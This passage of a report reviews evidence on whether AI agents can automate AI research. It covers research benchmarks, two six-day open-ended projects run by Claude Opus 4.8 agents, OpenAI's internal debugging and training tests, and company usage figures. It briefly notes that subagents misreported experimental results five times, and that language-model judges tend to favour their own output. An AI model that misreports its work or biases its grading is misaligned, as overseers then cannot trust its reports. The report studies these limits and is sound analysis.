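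The 14% can't be compared with a human score, because Wu and colleagues didn't have people attempt the tasks under the same conditions. Experts did build a working solution to every task, which shows that the tasks are possible, but those experts had also chosen the claims and defined what counted as success. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the attempts, backed by automatic checks. Sol was also one of the ten agents tested, which could bias the marking because language models tended to favour their own output in earlier studies, though Sol came only fourth.

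The result is at best indirect evidence about machine learning engineering. Average scores ranged from 34% on radio-frequency filters to 84% in computational materials science, so unfamiliar software and physics may explain many of the failures. The difficulty with validation seems more likely to carry over to machine learning, where engineers also have to notice when an experiment has run smoothly but measured the wrong thing.

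### Beating a published result

Replicating a paper means getting its result by the method it describes, while exceeding it means getting a better result by any method. An agent might faithfully rebuild a complicated method without knowing how to improve it, or beat the method's score with a stock technique and produce no new insight. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and classes PaperBench with the tests that recover known findings. It uses papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents matched the published results on a minority of its tasks.

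*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 machine learning problems taken from 17 papers, each with a dataset and a measure of success. Agents had 24 hours and one powerful GPU. They were given no starter code and were not told the best published score or the method behind it. Agents beat that score on four tasks and fell short on the other 16.

| Task | Best published | Best agent | What the agent did |
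|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.93 | Combined two language models where the paper had used one |
| How similar two sentences are (correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 | Averaged the ratings of three models |
| What a pronoun refers to (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 | Retrained a newer model than the 2020 record had used |
| Forecasting ride-share data (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 | Trained a small network on this dataset |

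These are all sensible uses of standard engineering techniques. The published scores also weren't always strong baselines. The ride-share record, for example, was set by a general-purpose forecasting model whose developers hadn't tuned it for that dataset. Lupidi and colleagues also tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold at least ten times each on every task, and one success in those 140 or more attempts counted as a win. Only 1.58% of results beat the published score.

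The 16 failures are just as hard to generalise from. The agents ran on GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models, which were old or small by the standards of February 2026, and often failed to submit a valid solution. The testers also supplied ready-made models only up to 2021, while some of the published records were much more recent.

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a newer system, Google's ScientistTwo, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems from machine learning conference papers. They report an average cost of about $3,800 per problem in the 33 cases with a cost analysis. Most of the evidence comes from Google, and improving on one paper's method can be easier than beating the best published result. Even so, four out of 20 is probably a large underestimate of what agents could do by late 2026, at least on problems that come with a dataset and an automatic score.

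## Open-ended projects, AI companies' records and the dispute over automation

RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench each give an agent a predefined goal and a fixed scoring method, but researchers often have neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without either by giving them the central questions of two real papers and asking the papers' own authors to review what the agents produced.

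### Two research projects from start to finish

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and neither was public yet, which ruled out contamination. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" down into traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, so that it goes off when new data make the model less accurate but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

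Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had six days, rented GPUs, access to the open web and $3,000 to spend on the language model. It could also delegate work to subagents and get AI reviews of its drafts. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original five-day deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

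The agents were able to do the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. The scaffold bug was the only technical problem they couldn't solve. They did better than the project's collaborators had expected, since nine of the 11 who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors.

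The authors still rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own first ideas, but the work went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty.

The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small experiments on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it wrote a paper concluding that signals from inside the model were no help, rather than design better experiments or look for another approach. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

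The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It settled on one after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results, and ignored the other two. Its measurements were also weak. For example, it trained the model on cheerful text and then measured cheerfulness largely by counting cheerful words, which might only show that the model had picked up the vocabulary.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no faked results in the final papers, and the main agent caught the error all five times that subagents misreported results.

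Two rejections are poor evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave a median forecast of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that forecast were exactly right, two independent projects would both fail about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The logs are more useful than the count because they record how the agents failed. A rerun of the alarm project using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, went wrong in much the same way, except that this agent found real data to work with and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

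There was no human comparison either. The original authors worked on their papers for months, and nobody knows what they would have produced in six days. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left resources unused, and that the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments rather than the number. That seems right for these two papers. A harder problem is that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same question in their own way. This may have made them harsher, although a circular measurement is a flaw no matter who wrote the paper. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

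The results are also becoming outdated, as OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, was not a fair candidate, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research.

### OpenAI's debugging and training tests

AI companies can test agents on work that outsiders never see. In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" self-improvement capability. The test also includes six tasks that require the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without being told what to look for.

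This is one of the more realistic tests of research engineering, and because the code is private, contamination is less of a worry than with old Kaggle contests. But the set includes only bugs that someone had already found and fixed, so it leaves out errors that spoil an experiment without anyone ever noticing. The "hours to days" figure describes how long the successful fixes took, so it isn't a human baseline. A second researcher given the same 41 bugs and a time limit might solve nearly all of them, or fewer than Astra did.

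Another of OpenAI's tests, called NanoGPT, measures how well an agent can speed up the training of a small language model. The agent gets one GPU and a working training program, and has to reach a set level of quality in as little time as possible. Its score is the fraction of the training time it saves:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

An agent that saves no training time scores 0%, and a score of 100% would require training the model instantly. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it would cut a one-hour run to about 17 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast. The scale makes improvements near the top look small. A score of 80% is less than eight points higher, but it means training five times as fast as the original program.

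Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. Kirgis and colleagues note that the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten a human baseline in a similar exercise in May. OpenAI cautions that tuning a small model on one GPU doesn't show that an agent could design and run training on the scale of its leading models.

PostTrainBench Lite tests a later stage of training. The agent has five hours and one GPU to improve a raw language model at a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding. It scores 0 if the model gets no better and 1 if the model matches or exceeds a reference version already trained to follow instructions. The reference version is a kind of human baseline, but it is easier to match than it may seem because its developers wanted a model that was good at many things, while the agent needs to improve only one skill.

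By November OpenAI had raised its overall rating. It placed GPT-6.2 Astra at "High" for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). A "High" rating is compatible with the two rejected papers, because the standard for that level is a mid-career research engineer, who can be very useful to a company without choosing the experiments.

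### Records of everyday work

Besides tests of what agents can do under set conditions, there are company records of what researchers use them for. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. OpenAI compared the total running time of its agents, counted in eight-hour days, with the working time of its staff. The figure doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a day an agent spends on a useless fix counts as much as a day spent on a breakthrough.

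OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

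A doubling in seven months is impressive, but the tasks weren't a fixed set, because researchers choose what to hand over. The success rate understates progress if they give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstates it if they learn what agents are good at and hand over only that. Grouping tasks by length corrects for this only partly, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. An AI judge may also miss the kind of failure seen in the two rejected papers, where the code worked but the conclusions didn't follow.

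In September, Anthropic published a broader estimate, based on ratings by its own models. It estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is probably real, because overrating Claude's role equally in both months couldn't have produced it. The 26% figure is much less certain, because it depends on what counts as leading a piece of work.

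A public example shows how hard this is to decide. OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, after receiving only a brief prompt. Sol found suitable training configurations, chose the GPUs and ran the post-training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved researchers several weeks. But the work seems closer to carrying out an established procedure than to inventing one. A classifier could reasonably label either Sol or the people who designed the procedure as having led the work.

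### Whether agents are close to automating AI research

OpenAI believes that agents are already speeding up its research meaningfully, and it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement. Some outside evaluators see the same trend, including METR, whose study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is saturation, which has led OpenAI to replace some of its own older tests.

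Kirgis and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that most of the evidence comes from tasks with a fixed, narrow metric, which an agent can improve by trying one change after another. Such trial and error doesn't work for deciding what evidence would settle a question, or for recognising that a whole approach has failed. A model could therefore score near the maximum on every automatically scored test and still be poor at both.

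One reply is that judgment may be trainable too. The AI reviewers in the case studies noticed most of the serious flaws, so developers might be able to use such reviews to train agents to avoid them. Kirgis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

People who agree about what agents can do may still disagree about how much faster research would go. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

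overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A project might need 100 days, half of them for engineering. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, it takes 5 days instead of 50. The other work still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

Sceptics can use this calculation to explain why impressive agents might have modest effects, but it also shows how quickly those effects could grow. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the whole project would go 5.3 times as fast, and at 99% it would go 9.2 times as fast. A modest speed-up today is therefore weak evidence against a large one later, if agents keep taking over the remaining work. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

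The calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they generally don't. In May 2026 METR distinguished between the speed-up on old tasks (the ones people did before they had AI), the speed-up on new tasks (the ones they choose to do with it), and the increase in the value of what they produce. The three can differ greatly for the same person. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding ten times as fast.

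| | Coding | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old week, without AI | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| The same work, with AI | 2 hours | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| New week, with AI | 20 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| The new week's work, without AI | 200 hours | 20 hours | 220 hours |

The speed-up on old tasks is 40/22, or 1.8 times. In this example, though, the researcher still works 40 hours. She codes for as long as before and gets ten times as much of it done, so the speed-up on new tasks is 220/40, or 5.5 times.

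Her output is probably not worth 5.5 times as much, because much of the extra code is code she didn't think worth writing when it was slow. If she uses her time well, and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, the value of her output has grown by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.5. The factor is at least 1.8 because she could have done 1.8 times as much of her old work. It is at most 5.5 because before AI she could have done a smaller version of her new week, and she preferred the old one.

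A researcher who says that this week's work would have taken a month without AI is describing the speed-up on new tasks, which is likely to be the largest of the three. The pace of AI progress depends more on the speed-up in value, which is the hardest to measure.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than labour. Agents can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the company still needs GPUs to run them. Among OpenAI researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase. That same month, new security rules cut the computing power going to Astra-class training experiments by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed, according to OpenAI. This suggests that demand for GPUs is high.

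The reply is that good engineering saves computing power. A bug can waste a whole experiment, and if a training program runs 3.6 times as fast, the same GPUs can run 3.6 times as many experiments. These savings ease the limit on computing power but don't remove it, especially if the most informative experiments are very large.

The difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces, which worries Chan, Padarath and colleagues, looks less serious inside AI companies. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, partly because fewer people came. People still have to rescue many of the longer tasks, but this has not prevented rapid adoption.

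Choosing what to study is harder to assess, because hardly anyone measures it. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves, and usage figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The importance of this skill is also unclear. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on well-defined measures. If most progress comes from thousands of small gains in training code and data, agents could still contribute much of it despite the weaknesses they found.
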